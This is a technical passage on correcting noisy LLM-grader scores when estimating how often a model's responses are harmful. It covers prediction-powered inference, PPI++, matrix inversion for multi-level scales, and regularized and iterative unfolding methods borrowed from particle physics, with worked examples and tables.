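An evaluator who has random labels from the model under test can instead use prediction-powered inference, or PPI, which doesn't need the sensitivity or specificity at all. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, proposed this formula for an average:

estimate = average grade + average of (label − grade) on the labelled transcripts

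Grades and labels are 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. In the worked example, the average grade is 0.14. Among the labelled transcripts, the labels average 0.05 and the grades average 0.14, so the average error (label minus grade) is −0.09. Adding this error to the average grade gives an estimate of 0.05, or 5%.

The method makes no assumption about how the grader errs. It does need the labelled transcripts to be a random sample of the same population as the others. Its variance is approximately

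Var(grade)/n + Var(label − grade)/m

where m is again the number of labelled transcripts. When the grader is accurate, the differences between labels and grades vary little, and the second term is small. When the grader is poor, they can vary more than the labels themselves, and the grader then makes the estimate worse. For the worked grader, with unlimited grading, PPI beats hand labelling only when the true rate is between about 10.5% and 89.5%. That is a wider range than for the Rogan-Gladen correction, but it still excludes a rate of 5%.

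*PPI++* (2023) addresses this with a weight λ on the grader's contribution:

estimate = average label + λ × (average grade on the other transcripts − average grade on the labelled ones)

Setting λ to 0 gives hand labelling alone, and setting it to 1 gives plain PPI. The best value depends on how much a flag raises the probability of harm. In the example, 32% of flagged transcripts are harmful, compared with 0.6% of unflagged ones, so the increase is about 0.32. Plain PPI treats that increase as 1. With 2,000 graded transcripts and 200 labelled ones, the best λ is 0.29, slightly below 0.32 because the graded transcripts are also a sample.

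The table shows standard errors in percentage points for this grader, from the large-sample formulas, with 200 random labels and 2,000 other graded transcripts:

| True harmful rate | Rogan-Gladen | Plain PPI | Hand labels alone | PPI++ with the best λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.79 | 2.24 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| 5% | 2.82 | 2.28 | 1.54 | 1.35 |
| 20% | 2.92 | 2.40 | 2.83 | 2.03 |
| 50% | 3.00 | 2.50 | 3.54 | 2.29 |

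Theory predicts the order of the three grader-based methods. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen and colleagues prove that plain PPI has a lower variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction for every imperfect grader that is better than chance, and that PPI++ with the best λ has the lowest variance possible. The proof requires the labelled responses to be a random sample from the same population as the test responses, and both sets to be large. Filling class quotas or borrowing a calibration set from another model violates the random-sampling requirement. The team's summary for general readers accordingly describes the PPI approach as "often, though not always" more reliable for the same number of labels.

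The team also tested the methods on Chatbot Arena votes for three pairs of models, with 414 to 494 votes per pair. Two language models served as graders, and a random 10% of the votes served as labels. The 90% intervals averaged 0.76 to 0.96 in length for Rogan-Gladen, 0.35 to 0.44 for plain PPI, and 0.27 to 0.30 for PPI++. The Rogan-Gladen intervals cover most of the possible range because these graders had a J of only 0.14 to 0.46. But the 41 to 49 human votes used as labels would alone give an interval no longer than about 0.26 by the standard formula, so the graders seem to have contributed little even to PPI++.

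### How much a grader can add

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that an unbiased method that combines labels on randomly chosen transcripts with yes-or-no grades can multiply the effective number of labels by at most 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between grade and label. Scoring more transcripts with the grader does not raise this limit. In the worked example, ρ² is about 0.25, so 200 labels count as at most 268.

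They also showed that the factor is at most two when the grader is right no more often than the model under test succeeds at its task. They mainly had in mind new models that outperform their graders, but a safety evaluation can easily meet this condition. The example meets it, because the model responds safely 95% of the time and the grader is right 90% of the time.

A high rate of agreement does not guarantee any gain. A grader that flags 5% of transcripts at random agrees with the true labels 90.5% of the time, slightly more often than the grader in the worked example, and its flag rate matches the true overall rate. But its grades are unrelated to the labels, so ρ is zero and the grades add nothing.

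PPI++ can also do worse than hand labelling when labels are few, because the evaluator has to estimate λ from the same labels. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) showed in *No Free Lunch* that, for normally distributed data and m labels, the method helps only when the correlation exceeds 1/√(m − 2). They also found that using the same labels to choose λ and compute the estimate introduces bias and tends to make the intervals too narrow. The usual remedy is to choose λ on one half of the labels, compute the estimate on the other half, then swap the halves and average. Estimation is even harder when harms are rare. At a 5% rate, 36% of samples of 20 labels contain no harmful response, and both hand labelling and PPI++ then return an estimate of zero.

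*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) uses simulations to derive a rule of thumb that a grader is worth using if ρ² is at least 0.4 and too poor to use if ρ² is below 0.2. For the grader in the worked example, ρ² is 0.07 at a true rate of 1%, between the two thresholds at 5%, and 0.64 at 50%. Evaluators should therefore calculate ρ² at the rate of harm they expect.

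For rare harms, the best way to raise ρ² is to reduce false alarms, even if the grader then misses more harm. When 5% of responses are harmful, a grader with a sensitivity of only 70% and a specificity of 99% has a ρ² of 0.53, twice that of the worked grader. Developers often tune safety graders to miss less harm and accept more false alarms, as Maple and colleagues did. That makes sense for catching individual harmful responses, but it makes the grader less useful for estimating how common they are.

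## Correcting a graded scale by exact inversion

A yes-or-no score counts a mildly harmful response the same as a catastrophic one. To measure severity, an evaluator can have the grader assign each response a level on a scale. The same correction applies to these grades. The evaluator estimates the full response matrix K from the calibration set and solves μ = Kλ for the true shares λ. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* does this by multiplying the graded shares μ by the inverse of K. With more than two levels, the correction still removes the bias but can add far more noise.

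### A five-level grader

Suppose a grader scores responses from 1 (harmless) to 5 (severely harmful). It assigns the right level with probability 0.5 and is otherwise one level off, equally often in each direction. At the two ends of the scale there is only one neighbouring level, so the grader is right there with probability 0.75. Its response matrix is:

| | True 1 | True 2 | True 3 | True 4 | True 5 |
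|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graded 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Graded 2 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Graded 3 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Graded 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Graded 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Suppose the true shares of the model's responses at levels 1 to 5 are 0.70, 0.15, 0.08, 0.05 and 0.02. The grader then reports, on average, 0.5625, 0.27, 0.09, 0.05 and 0.0275. It overstates the share at level 5, the most severe level, by more than a third because it gives a 5 to a quarter of the level 4 responses.

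Inverting the matrix gives a formula for each true share. Writing g₁ to g₅ for the graded shares, the one for level 5 is

level 5 share = 0.2g₁ − 0.6g₂ + g₃ − 1.4g₄ + 1.8g₅

The signs alternate because each step overcorrects. Some responses graded 5 are truly level 4, so the formula subtracts a multiple of the share graded 4. But that share also includes responses that are truly level 3 or 5, so the formula adds back a multiple of the share graded 3, and so on down the scale. Applied to the average graded shares, the formula gives exactly 0.02.

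A real evaluation has only a sample of n transcripts, so the weighted sum Σwᵢgᵢ has variance [Σwᵢ²gᵢ − (Σwᵢgᵢ)²]/n. With 1,000 transcripts, the estimate of 2% has a standard error of 2.0 percentage points, even if the evaluator knows the matrix perfectly. About one run in six gives a negative estimate. More than half of the variance comes from responses graded 1, 2 or 3, few of which involve severe harm.

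The raw share of 2.75% is biased by 0.75 points, but its standard error is only 0.5 points. Its mean squared error is therefore 0.8 squared points, compared with 4.0 for the corrected share. The next table compares the two shares at every level, using the square root of the mean squared error as the typical error. All figures are in percentage points.

| Level | True share | Average graded share | Typical error, raw | Typical error, inverted |
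|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 56.25 | 13.8 | 4.4 |
| 2 | 15 | 27 | 12.1 | 8.3 |
| 3 | 8 | 9 | 1.3 | 7.6 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 0.7 | 5.3 |
| 5 | 2 | 2.75 | 0.9 | 2.0 |

Inversion makes the estimates more accurate at levels 1 and 2, where the bias is large, and less accurate at the three levels that matter most for safety. At level 5, it would need about 6,600 transcripts to be as accurate as the raw share. At level 4, no number of transcripts would be enough, because the grader's errors happen to cancel there. Labelling 200 random responses by hand and ignoring the grader would give a standard error of 1.0 point at level 5, half that of the inverted estimate.

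The raw shares still aren't trustworthy, because an evaluator doesn't know their bias in advance and a different true distribution could make it much larger. But the example shows that removing all of the bias can add too much variance, which is why physicists use penalties and early stopping to remove only part of it.

### Why inversion amplifies noise

Two quite different models can look almost the same to this grader:

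| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, true share (%) | 70 | 15 | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Model B, true share (%) | 72 | 10 | 14 | 0 | 4 |
| Model A, graded share (%) | 56.25 | 27 | 9 | 5 | 2.75 |
| Model B, graded share (%) | 56.5 | 26.5 | 9.5 | 4.5 | 3 |

Model B produces twice as many responses at the most severe level and none at the level below. Yet no graded share differs by more than half a percentage point, and with 1,000 transcripts every difference is smaller than its standard error. Inversion therefore distinguishes between these models, and many others, using differences that chance could easily produce.

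A response matrix shrinks the differences between true distributions by an amount that depends on their shape. This grader preserves about 90% of a gradual shift from low levels to high ones, but less than 10% of a zigzag in which levels 1, 3 and 5 gain and levels 2 and 4 lose, as they do between models A and B. Errors of one level in either direction mix neighboring levels, which cancels most of a zigzag's gains and losses but barely affects a gradual shift.

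The shrinkage factors, here 1, 0.90, 0.65, 0.35 and 0.095, are the *singular values* of the matrix. Inversion divides by them to undo the shrinkage, so it multiplies any zigzag in the graded shares by 1/0.095, or about 10.5. Chance fluctuations contain a little of every shape, so inversion amplifies their zigzag part too. The *condition number*, the largest singular value divided by the smallest, measures how strongly inversion can amplify noise, and here it is also about 10.5.

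The zigzag also makes the errors at neighbouring levels negatively correlated. In the example, the errors in the corrected shares of levels 4 and 5 have a correlation of −0.94, so when one estimate is too high, the other is almost always too low. These errors largely cancel in the mean level. The corrected mean has a standard error of 0.038, against 0.032 for the raw mean, but it is centred on the true value of 1.54, while the raw mean is centred on 1.71. An evaluator who needs only the mean, and knows the matrix well, can therefore use inversion with little loss of precision.

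Höcker and Kartvelishvili explain the mechanism with two bins in *SVD Approach to Data Unfolding*. Their hypothetical detector has singular values of 1 and ε, where ε is 1 for a perfect detector and close to 0 for one that can hardly distinguish the bins. Inversion leaves the total count unchanged and divides the difference between the two counts by ε. If the measured difference is no larger than its chance fluctuation, and ε is below one over the square root of the total count, the amplified noise dominates the result.

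For a yes-or-no grader with equal sensitivity and specificity, ε equals Youden's index J. The grader from the previous section that was right 90% of the time has an ε of 0.8 and a condition number of only 1.25. With 1,000 responses, ε would have to fall below about 0.03 before noise dominated in this sense. Noise from the graded transcripts was therefore a minor problem in that section, although the errors in the estimated specificity were not minor.

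With many bins, inversion can fail completely. Kuusela gives the example of a two-peaked histogram with at most a few hundred counts in each bin. Inverting the blurred version gives values of around 10¹³, some positive and some negative. The fit is working correctly, but the data alone do not contain enough information to rule out such extreme answers. Kuusela notes that when a square matrix has an inverse and the inverted histogram has no negative values, that histogram is the maximum-likelihood estimate, the one that makes the observed counts most probable.

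### Real graders

The six-level simulation in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* shows the same trade-off. It used 1,000 items, 200 calibration items and a simulated grader whose scores drifted towards the middle. The levels were named after conference review categories. The true count at "weak accept" was 250, the raw count averaged 312, and the corrected estimate was 265. At the rare top level, the true count was 50, the raw average was 43, and the corrected average was 57.

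Those averages cover ten runs, but an evaluator has only one, and a single run varies about three times as much as the paper's standard errors for the averages. In a single run, the raw top-level count would typically be off by about 8 items and the corrected count by about 12. The correction is still clearly better at "weak accept", where the raw bias is 62 items.

Real graders can be much harder to invert than these examples. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026) compared scores from three vision-language models with human scores for answers to questions about images, on a five-level scale. LLaVA-Critic-7B, a model trained for grading, matched the human score 33% of the time and was off by two or more levels 24% of the time. When people gave an answer a 4, it gave a 4 in 39% of cases and a 5 in 41%. When people gave a 5, it gave a 4 in 38% of cases and a 5 in 47%.

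With columns that similar, the graded scores give inversion very little information about the true ones. If a tenth of all answers improved from a true 4 to a true 5, no graded share would change by more than 0.6 percentage points. The published matrix has a condition number above 100. Some of the similarity may come from the labels, since only one person scored each answer. On a captioning dataset with several annotators per item, the same grader gave the lowest score to 99.6% of the captions that deserved it. An evaluator therefore has to measure the matrix on the task being evaluated.

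The other two graders erred in different ways. Phi-4's most common grade was a 4 at every true level, while Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the extremes and gave the top score to 11% of the worst answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* suggests that evaluators with few labels could assume a banded matrix, in which grades differ only slightly from the true level. This assumption would reduce the number of labels needed, but it would be wrong for all three of these graders.

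The share of severe harms is especially hard to estimate when a grader avoids the end of the scale. In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026), language models scored clinical drawings from 0 to 5. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 5 to only 3 of the 100 drawings that deserved one, and most errors at the top of the scale were 5s graded as 4s. If a safety grader did this, an evaluator would have to infer the share of the worst responses from a handful of top grades. Adding worked examples to the prompt raised GPT-5's correct 5s from 22 to 52 out of 100. Improving the prompt before correcting the scores can therefore reduce how much the correction amplifies noise, although the pull towards the centre remained in every version tested.

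### When a noisy matrix looks better than the true one

A condition number calculated from a small calibration set can make the matrix look easier to invert than it is, so a low value can be an unreliable basis for deciding to invert.

Zhu and colleagues found this effect in simulated jet measurements with 40 bins. They chose the blurring formula, so they knew the true response matrix. Its condition number was 1.7 × 10¹⁷. They then estimated the matrix 1,000 times in the usual way, each time from 100,000 simulated events. The median condition number of the estimates was 2.6 × 10³, more than 10¹³ times smaller.

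When the team inverted without regularization, the true matrix gave the worst results in most bins and the noisy estimate gave the best. A condition number of 10¹⁷ is large enough for a computer's rounding errors to ruin the answer, and the team suspects these errors caused the bias it saw. Noise in the estimated matrix acted as accidental regularization, but the results were still poor with every matrix. With deliberate regularization, the order reversed and the noisy estimate had the largest errors.

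Zhu and colleagues explain the effect with a theorem from *The condition number of a randomly perturbed matrix* (Tao and Vu, 2007). A matrix has a tiny singular value when some combination of its columns almost cancels, and random noise is very unlikely to preserve that cancellation. Tao and Vu proved that, under broad conditions, a matrix very probably has a moderate condition number after random noise is added, however large its condition number was before. Their result concerns large matrices, so it gives no usable number for a five-level scale.

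Suppose a grader cannot distinguish level 4 from level 5. The last two columns of its true matrix are then identical, so the matrix has no inverse. But if the evaluator labels 40 responses at each level, chance will typically make corresponding entries in those columns differ by around 10 percentage points. The estimated matrix will then have an inverse, and the correction will divide the severe responses between levels 4 and 5 on the basis of noise.

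Noise can also make a matrix look worse than it is. In the five-level example, the smallest singular value is 0.095, and with 40 labels per level its standard error is about 0.08. An estimate one standard error too high would give a condition number of about 6, and an estimate one standard error too low would give about 70. The standard error of the corrected level 5 share rises from 2.0 points with a known matrix to about 4.9 by the usual approximation, which understates the error when the matrix is this uncertain. Before trusting a condition number, an evaluator should check that the smallest singular value is several times larger than its standard error.

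### Why two levels are easier than three

*Judging LLMs on a Simplex* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) shows that ranking models by their grades alone, without the calibration labels that are so expensive for a graded scale, can work with two levels but generally not with three or more.

Their argument is geometric. With three levels, each possible distribution of grades is a point in a triangle called a simplex. Each column of the response matrix is the distribution of grades for one true level, so it is also a point in the simplex. These three points are the corners of a smaller triangle, which contains the graded distribution of any model. An evaluator who knows the corners can calculate a model's true shares exactly from where its point lies relative to them. If the smaller triangle is almost flat, a slight movement of the point changes the calculated shares a great deal, so noise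 in the grades is amplified.

With two levels, the triangle becomes a line segment. Without labels, the evaluator doesn't know where the segment's ends are and so can't calculate a true rate. But the order of the models along the line doesn't depend on where the ends are, so the ranking is correct if the grader has the same error rates for every model and flags harmful responses more often than harmless ones.

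With three levels, many different triangles can enclose the same points, and they can imply different rankings. Suppose a grader scores harm from 1 to 3 and gives two models these grades:

| | Graded 1 | Graded 2 | Graded 3 | Mean if the grader is perfect | Mean if half of true 3s get a 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 20% | 60% | 20% | 2.00 | 2.20 |
| Model D | 35% | 35% | 30% | 1.95 | 2.25 |

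Model C is more harmful on average if the grader is perfect, but model D is more harmful if the grader marks half of the most harmful responses down by one level. The grades are identical in both cases, so determining which model is more harmful requires labels or an assumption about the grader, not more transcripts. Vossler and colleagues note that the ranking can still be clear when the models' grades differ widely.

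In practice, factors other than the number of levels also mattered. The team tested a Bayesian ranking method that makes its assumptions about the grader explicit. On Omni-MATH, a set of mathematics problems graded on three levels, its 95% intervals contained a model's true rank only 56% of the time. Coverage rose to 72% when the team partly relaxed the assumption that a grader errs in the same way on every model, and to 90% when they relaxed it much further. But on two other multi-level benchmarks, coverage was already 92% and 100% under the strict assumption. On one of these, MTBench, the models' scores were far enough apart that almost any method ranked them correctly.

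## Regularized correction and the bias it adds

Grades alone cannot reliably distinguish the previous section's models A and B, so any stable correction has to add an assumption. Physicists usually add it by penalizing implausible answers, or by starting from a guess, improving it in steps and stopping early. Both methods reduce the noise but shift the average answer towards one that fits the assumption.

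### Penalizing rough answers

Unlike inversion, Tikhonov regularization accepts some misfit with the measured data in exchange for a more plausible answer. In Kuusela's notation, it minimizes

(y − Kλ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (y − Kλ) + δ‖Lλ‖²

The first term is the misfit: the squared gaps between the measured counts y and the counts that λ would produce, each divided by its variance, which the diagonal matrix C holds. The second term is the penalty. The matrix L computes some measure of roughness, such as the differences between neighbouring levels, ‖Lλ‖² adds up the squares, and δ sets how much they count. Both terms are quadratic, so the minimum has an exact formula (ᵀ means swapping rows and columns):

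λ̂ = (KᵀC⁻¹K + δLᵀL)⁻¹ KᵀC⁻¹y

With δ = 0 and an invertible K, this is plain inversion.

Schmitt (2012), in *TUnfold, an algorithm for correcting migration effects in high energy physics*, describes a widely used program with three basic versions of L. They penalize the size of the shares, the differences between neighbours (the slope), or the changes in those differences (the curvature). When δ is very large, a size penalty pushes every share towards zero, or towards equal shares if the total is fixed. A slope penalty makes the shares equal across all levels. A curvature penalty gives a straight line, as *An Unfolding Method for High Energy Physics Experiments* points out.

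Bunse and colleagues prefer the curvature penalty for ordered categories because it is zero for any distribution that follows a straight line across the levels. A slope penalty is zero only for the uniform distribution, which stays the same when the levels are reordered.

This example applies a slope penalty with δ = 0.05 to the five-level grader. For simplicity, it omits C and uses the graded shares in place of counts, and the value of δ is meaningful only with that scaling. Höcker and Kartvelishvili show that such a penalty works as a smooth filter that keeps a fraction s²/(s² + δ) of each pattern in the data, where s measures how well the grader preserves the pattern relative to the pattern's roughness. Here the penalty keeps 98% of a gradual shift from low levels to high ones but only 5% of the zigzag that separates models A and B. The penalized formula multiplies any zigzag in the grades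 by 0.5, whereas inversion multiplies it by 10.5.

The next table applies several versions to the average graded shares, so the gaps from the truth are pure bias. All figures are percentages.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True share | 70 | 15 | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Raw graded share | 56.25 | 27 | 9 | 5 | 2.75 |
| Slope penalty | 62.0 | 25.8 | 5.1 | 4.4 | 2.7 |
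| Curvature penalty | 63.7 | 25.1 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| Slope penalty on levels 2 to 5 only | 70.9 | 13.0 | 9.3 | 4.6 | 2.3 |

With the ordinary slope penalty, the average level 5 estimate is 2.7%, a bias of 0.7 points, which is almost as large as the raw share's 0.75. With 1,000 transcripts, the penalty cuts the standard error from 2.0 points to 0.6, but the typical error is still 1.0 point, slightly more than the raw share's 0.9. Grading more transcripts won't help unless the evaluator also lowers δ.

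The direction of the bias is hard to guess. An extreme slope penalty would set the share at every level to 20%, so an upward bias at level 5 is expected. Yet a weaker slope penalty lowers level 3 from 8% to 5.1%, even though an extreme one would raise it. The curvature penalty raises level 5 to 3.2% at δ = 0.05, but an extreme version would fit a straight line from 48% at level 1 to −8% at level 5. An evaluator therefore can't call a smoothness penalty conservative, in the sense of erring towards more reported harm, without checking it at the strength actually used.

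### When most responses are harmless

The slope penalty performs badly here because the true distribution drops sharply, from 70% of responses at level 1 to 15% at level 2. That step accounts for 98% of the penalty on the true distribution. The easiest way to reduce the penalty is to move responses from level 1 to level 2. That would predict too many responses graded 3, so the fit takes some away from level 3, and smaller errors spread down the scale.

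In safety data, a sharp drop in the number of responses from the harmless score to the next one is normal. A well-behaved model refuses or answers harmlessly most of the time, and its mildly harmful responses need not be common. A jet spectrum in particle physics is also steep, but it usually falls smoothly from bin to bin.

One remedy is to penalize only the differences that ought to be small. Schmitt's program lets the user set the conditions for particular bins or groups of bins, and an evaluator could do the same by leaving out the step from level 1 to level 2. The last row of the table shows the result at the same δ. The level 5 bias falls from 0.7 points to 0.3, and levels 1 and 2 land within about two points of the truth. With 1,000 transcripts and a known response matrix, the typical errors in percentage points are:

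| Level | Raw | Inverted | Slope penalty | Slope penalty on levels 2 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.8 | 4.4 | 8.2 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 12.1 | 8.3 | 10.9 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 7.6 | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 5.3 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

The restricted penalty beats inversion at every level, and beats the raw score at levels 1, 2 and 5. This is a favourable case, though, because the true shares in the example decline fairly evenly from level 2 to level 5. Model B's true shares at those levels are 10%, 14%, 0% and 4%, and the same penalty gives it an average level 5 estimate of 2.4%, well below the true 4%. A model that rarely misbehaves but does so severely, perhaps because one jailbreak works completely, would have shares more like model B's.

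The position of refusals on the scale matters too. By Bunse and colleagues' roughness measure, a distribution with everything in one middle category is the roughest possible. On a five-level scale, the same spike at one end is only a sixth as rough. A rubric that puts refusals in the middle, for instance between "helpful and safe" and "harmful", would make a smoothness penalty much worse.

### Stopping an iteration early

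The other main family needs no explicit penalty. Start with a guess at the true shares, work out what grades it predicts, and adjust each share according to how the actual grades differ. For a grader whose columns add up to one, the update is

new λⱼ = λⱼ × Σᵢ Kᵢⱼ gᵢ / (Kλ)ᵢ

where gᵢ is the share of responses graded i and (Kλ)ᵢ is the share that the current guess predicts. For detectors that lose events, physicists also divide by the fraction of events they detect from bin j.

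Suppose the first guess for the five-level example is flat, with 20% of responses at each level. Under that guess, three-quarters of the responses graded 5 would truly be level 5, and so would a quarter of those graded 4. The grader gives a 5 to 2.75% of responses and a 4 to 5% of them, so the new estimate for level 5 is 0.75 × 2.75 + 0.25 × 5, or 3.3%. The next round splits the grades again using the new estimates for each level. After four rounds, the estimate for level 5 is 2.5%.

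Particle physicists call this D'Agostini iteration, after a 1995 paper by Giulio D'Agostini, or "iterative Bayesian unfolding". Researchers had already found it in optics in 1972, astronomy in 1974, medical imaging in 1982 and particle physics in 1983, according to Kuusela.

The procedure is an *expectation-maximization* (EM) algorithm, a general method for finding the maximum-likelihood estimate when some data are missing. Here, the missing data are the true levels of the responses. If the evaluator knew these levels, they could estimate the true shares by counting. The expectation step splits the responses with each grade among the true levels, in the proportions that the current guess implies. The maximization step adds up the responses assigned to each level and uses the resulting shares as the new guess. No round can lower the likelihood of the observed grades, and the guesses converge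 to the maximum-likelihood estimate.

The word "Bayesian" comes from the splitting step, which uses Bayes' rule to get from P(grade | true level) to P(true level | grade). Kuusela calls the name an "unfortunate misnomer", and Schmitt describes the resemblance to Bayes' law as accidental. A Bayesian analysis would put a probability distribution over all possible sets of true shares, update it with the data, and report the spread of the updated distribution. D'Agostini iteration starts from a single guess and produces a single answer. If the response matrix has an inverse, the starting guess has no effect on the answer once the iteration has converged, whereas a Bayesian prior still affects the result for any finite amount of data.

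Tikhonov regularization has a stronger claim to be called Bayesian. Kuusela shows that a penalized maximum-likelihood estimate is also the posterior mode under a prior proportional to exp(−δ‖Lλ‖²).

The maximum-likelihood estimate is the noisy answer that regularization is meant to avoid. In Kuusela's demonstration, the iterative estimate looks reasonable after 100 iterations but has degenerated into spurious peaks by 100,000. Physicists therefore stop the iteration early. It fits broad features of the data in the first few rounds but needs many more to fit fine ones, where most of the noise is. In a 17-bin example by Schmitt, the misfit fell from 5.9 after 20 iterations to 4.2 after 100 and 3.9 after 1,000.

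Early stopping has the clear advantage over a Tikhonov formula that it never produces a negative share from a positive start. However, the answer still depends on the start. With zero iterations the answer is the start itself, and the number of iterations controls how far it moves away.

### Starting from the previous model

Physicists usually start the iteration from a simulated spectrum, and two of their standard penalties also draw the answer towards the simulation. Schmitt's program can penalize the difference between the two with the term ‖L(λ − λˢⁱᵐ)‖². The singular value decomposition (SVD) method of Höcker and Kartvelishvili divides each unknown count by the simulated one and penalizes curvature in these ratios. When that penalty is very strong, the ratios become equal and the answer takes on the simulation's shape. *Charge ratio of cosmic ray muons* (2024), which uses Schmitt's program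 on real data, explains that a weak penalty gives large fluctuations and a strong one biases the result towards the simulation.

This helps because, if the simulation is roughly right, the ratios vary smoothly even where the spectrum is steep, so the steep drop is no longer a problem. Evaluators have no simulation of a model's behaviour, and the obvious substitute is the measured distribution of the previous model version. Using it assumes that nothing changed between versions, which is often what the evaluation is supposed to test.

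How much this matters depends on the kind of change. Suppose the previous model's shares were 80%, 12%, 5%, 2% and 1%, and the new model has the true shares of the running example, so every harmful level has become more common. Four iterations from the old shares (four is the default in RooUnfold, a popular unfolding program) give 70.8%, 13.8%, 8.7%, 4.5% and 2.3%. The correction detects this regression easily because the grades changed a lot.

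Suppose the previous model was model A and the new one is model B, so that the true level 5 share has doubled from 2% to 4%. Four iterations starting from A's shares give an estimate of 2.2%, as does a slope penalty on the difference from A's shares with δ = 0.05. Anyone relying on either estimate would conclude that severe responses had hardly increased. This error is not due to chance, because the calculation uses average grades. A million transcripts would give the same answer at the same settings.

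This regression would also be hard to detect with inversion, but the inverted estimate would at least have a large standard error, while the regularized estimate looks precise. *Statistical unfolding of elementary particle spectra* (2015) found in simulations that this kind of bias can seriously reduce how often intervals contain the true value.

An easy precaution is to repeat the calculation from a different starting guess. With a flat starting guess, four iterations on model B's grades give 2.8%. This is also wrong, but the gap between 2.2% and 2.8% shows that the result depends partly on the starting guess.

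A starting share of exactly zero is worse. The update multiplies each share by a factor, so zero stays zero however many rounds follow, and every level therefore needs a positive starting share. If the previous evaluation found no severe responses and the evaluator starts from its results, the new model's corrected share of severe responses will be zero whatever the grades are.

An even simpler correction has the same weakness. Physicists sometimes multiply each measured count by the ratio of true to measured counts in the same bin of the simulation. Schmitt found that these "bin-by-bin" factors bias the result significantly towards the simulation and get the total number of events wrong. An evaluator does the same thing if they find that 2% of model A's responses were truly level 5 but 2.75% were graded 5, and then multiply the next model's score by 2/2.75. For model B, this also gives 2.2%.

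### Unfolding with neural networks

Newer methods in physics don't use bins. The best known is OmniFold (*OmniFold*, 2019), a version of the same EM algorithm. It starts from simulated events whose true and measured properties are both known, and gives each event a weight of one. A classifier, usually a neural network, learns to distinguish simulated measurements from real ones, and its output is used to reweight the simulation to match the data. A second classifier turns those weights into a function of the true properties alone. *A Practical Guide to Unbinned Unfolding* (2025) explains that these steps repeat for a preset number of iterations and change only the weights, not the events.

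So OmniFold also begins at the simulated distribution and moves away from it step by step. Its neural networks add further regularization that nobody chose explicitly. Kuusela treats the length of training and the network's architecture as part of this regularization, and shows simulations, all with 200 iterations, in which the networks train for either 10 or 100 passes through the data. One combination had trouble recovering features about as narrow as the detector's blurring. Kuusela says the properties of this implicit regularization are "not fully understood". An evaluator can calculate what a smoothness penalty favours, as in the five-level example, but can find out what a network favours only by running it on cases with known answers.

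OmniFold is appealing because it can use many properties of each event at once. In a safety evaluation, these might include the grade, the response's length and topic, and the grader's stated confidence. In physics, OmniFold has performed well, but not always better than older methods. The original study reported that it performed comparably to or better than D'Agostini iteration on simulated jets. On neutrino data, *Machine Learning-Assisted Unfolding for Neutrino Cross-section Measurements with the OmniFold Technique* (2025) found no strict improvement in fit over a conventional method, and suggested that this was partly because the public dataset was limited. *A High- and Variable-Dimensional Measurement of the Z+jets Differential Cross Section* (2026) compared OmniFold with 26 separate D'Agostini measurements on ATLAS data. The uncertainty that roughly represents each method's bias was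 slightly larger for OmniFold in the quantities that describe the inside of jets.

The problem of the zero start also has a more general form. *Preserving New Physics while Simultaneously Unfolding All Observables* (2021) states as a key assumption that the simulation must overlap with the data. If a new particle appears at a mass that the simulation never produces, there are no simulated events at that mass to reweight. An evaluator who reweighted an earlier model's labelled transcripts would miss a new kind of harm for the same reason. With only a few hundred labelled transcripts, where physicists have millions of simulated events, many harms would be absent from the transcripts.

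### Evidence from reviews and telescope data

Bunse and colleagues ran the closest published test of these ideas on graded text. They used book reviews with one to five stars, and recordings from a gamma-ray telescope divided into 12 energy classes. For each dataset, they trained a classifier on 20,000 labelled items and estimated the class shares in 5,000 test samples of 1,000 items each. Some samples had shares drawn at random from all possible distributions, while others had realistic shares taken from actual books or from a model of the Crab Nebula's spectrum.

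The main comparison is between adjusted counting with and without a curvature penalty. Adjusted counting corrects the classifier's counts with a response matrix, and a probabilistic version uses the classifier's probabilities instead of its hard decisions. The error measure multiplies each misplaced share by the number of classes it has to move, then divides the total by the largest possible value, so it runs from 0 to 1. In the table, "reg." marks the methods with the penalty.

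| Test samples | Raw counts | Adjusted | Adjusted, reg. | Probabilistic | Probabilistic, reg. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, random shares | 0.0534 | 0.0306 | 0.0306 | 0.0289 | 0.0289 |
| Reviews, realistic shares | 0.0295 | 0.0166 | 0.0166 | 0.0164 | 0.0164 |
| Telescope, random shares | 0.0422 | 0.0259 | 0.0226 | 0.0216 | 0.0196 |
| Telescope, realistic shares | 0.0574 | 0.0211 | 0.0140 | 0.0160 | 0.0095 |

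On the reviews, correcting the counts removed over 40% of the error, and adding the penalty changed nothing further. On the telescope data with realistic shares, the penalty cut the error of the probabilistic version from 0.0160 to 0.0095. That is like reducing the share of recordings that are one class off from 18% to 10%.

Several differences between the datasets could explain this. Twelve classes are harder to separate than five, so the uncorrected noise is probably worse. The realistic telescope distributions are also much smoother, with an average roughness of 0.0125 on the team's scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.0372 for the reviews. The review classifier was very good, which leaves less noise for a penalty to remove. The team tuned the penalty's strength on 1,000 validation samples with known shares, so the identical review scores may mean that tuning set the penalty close to zero.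 The unpenalized methods were also mildly regularized because, unlike plain inversion, they could not return negative shares.

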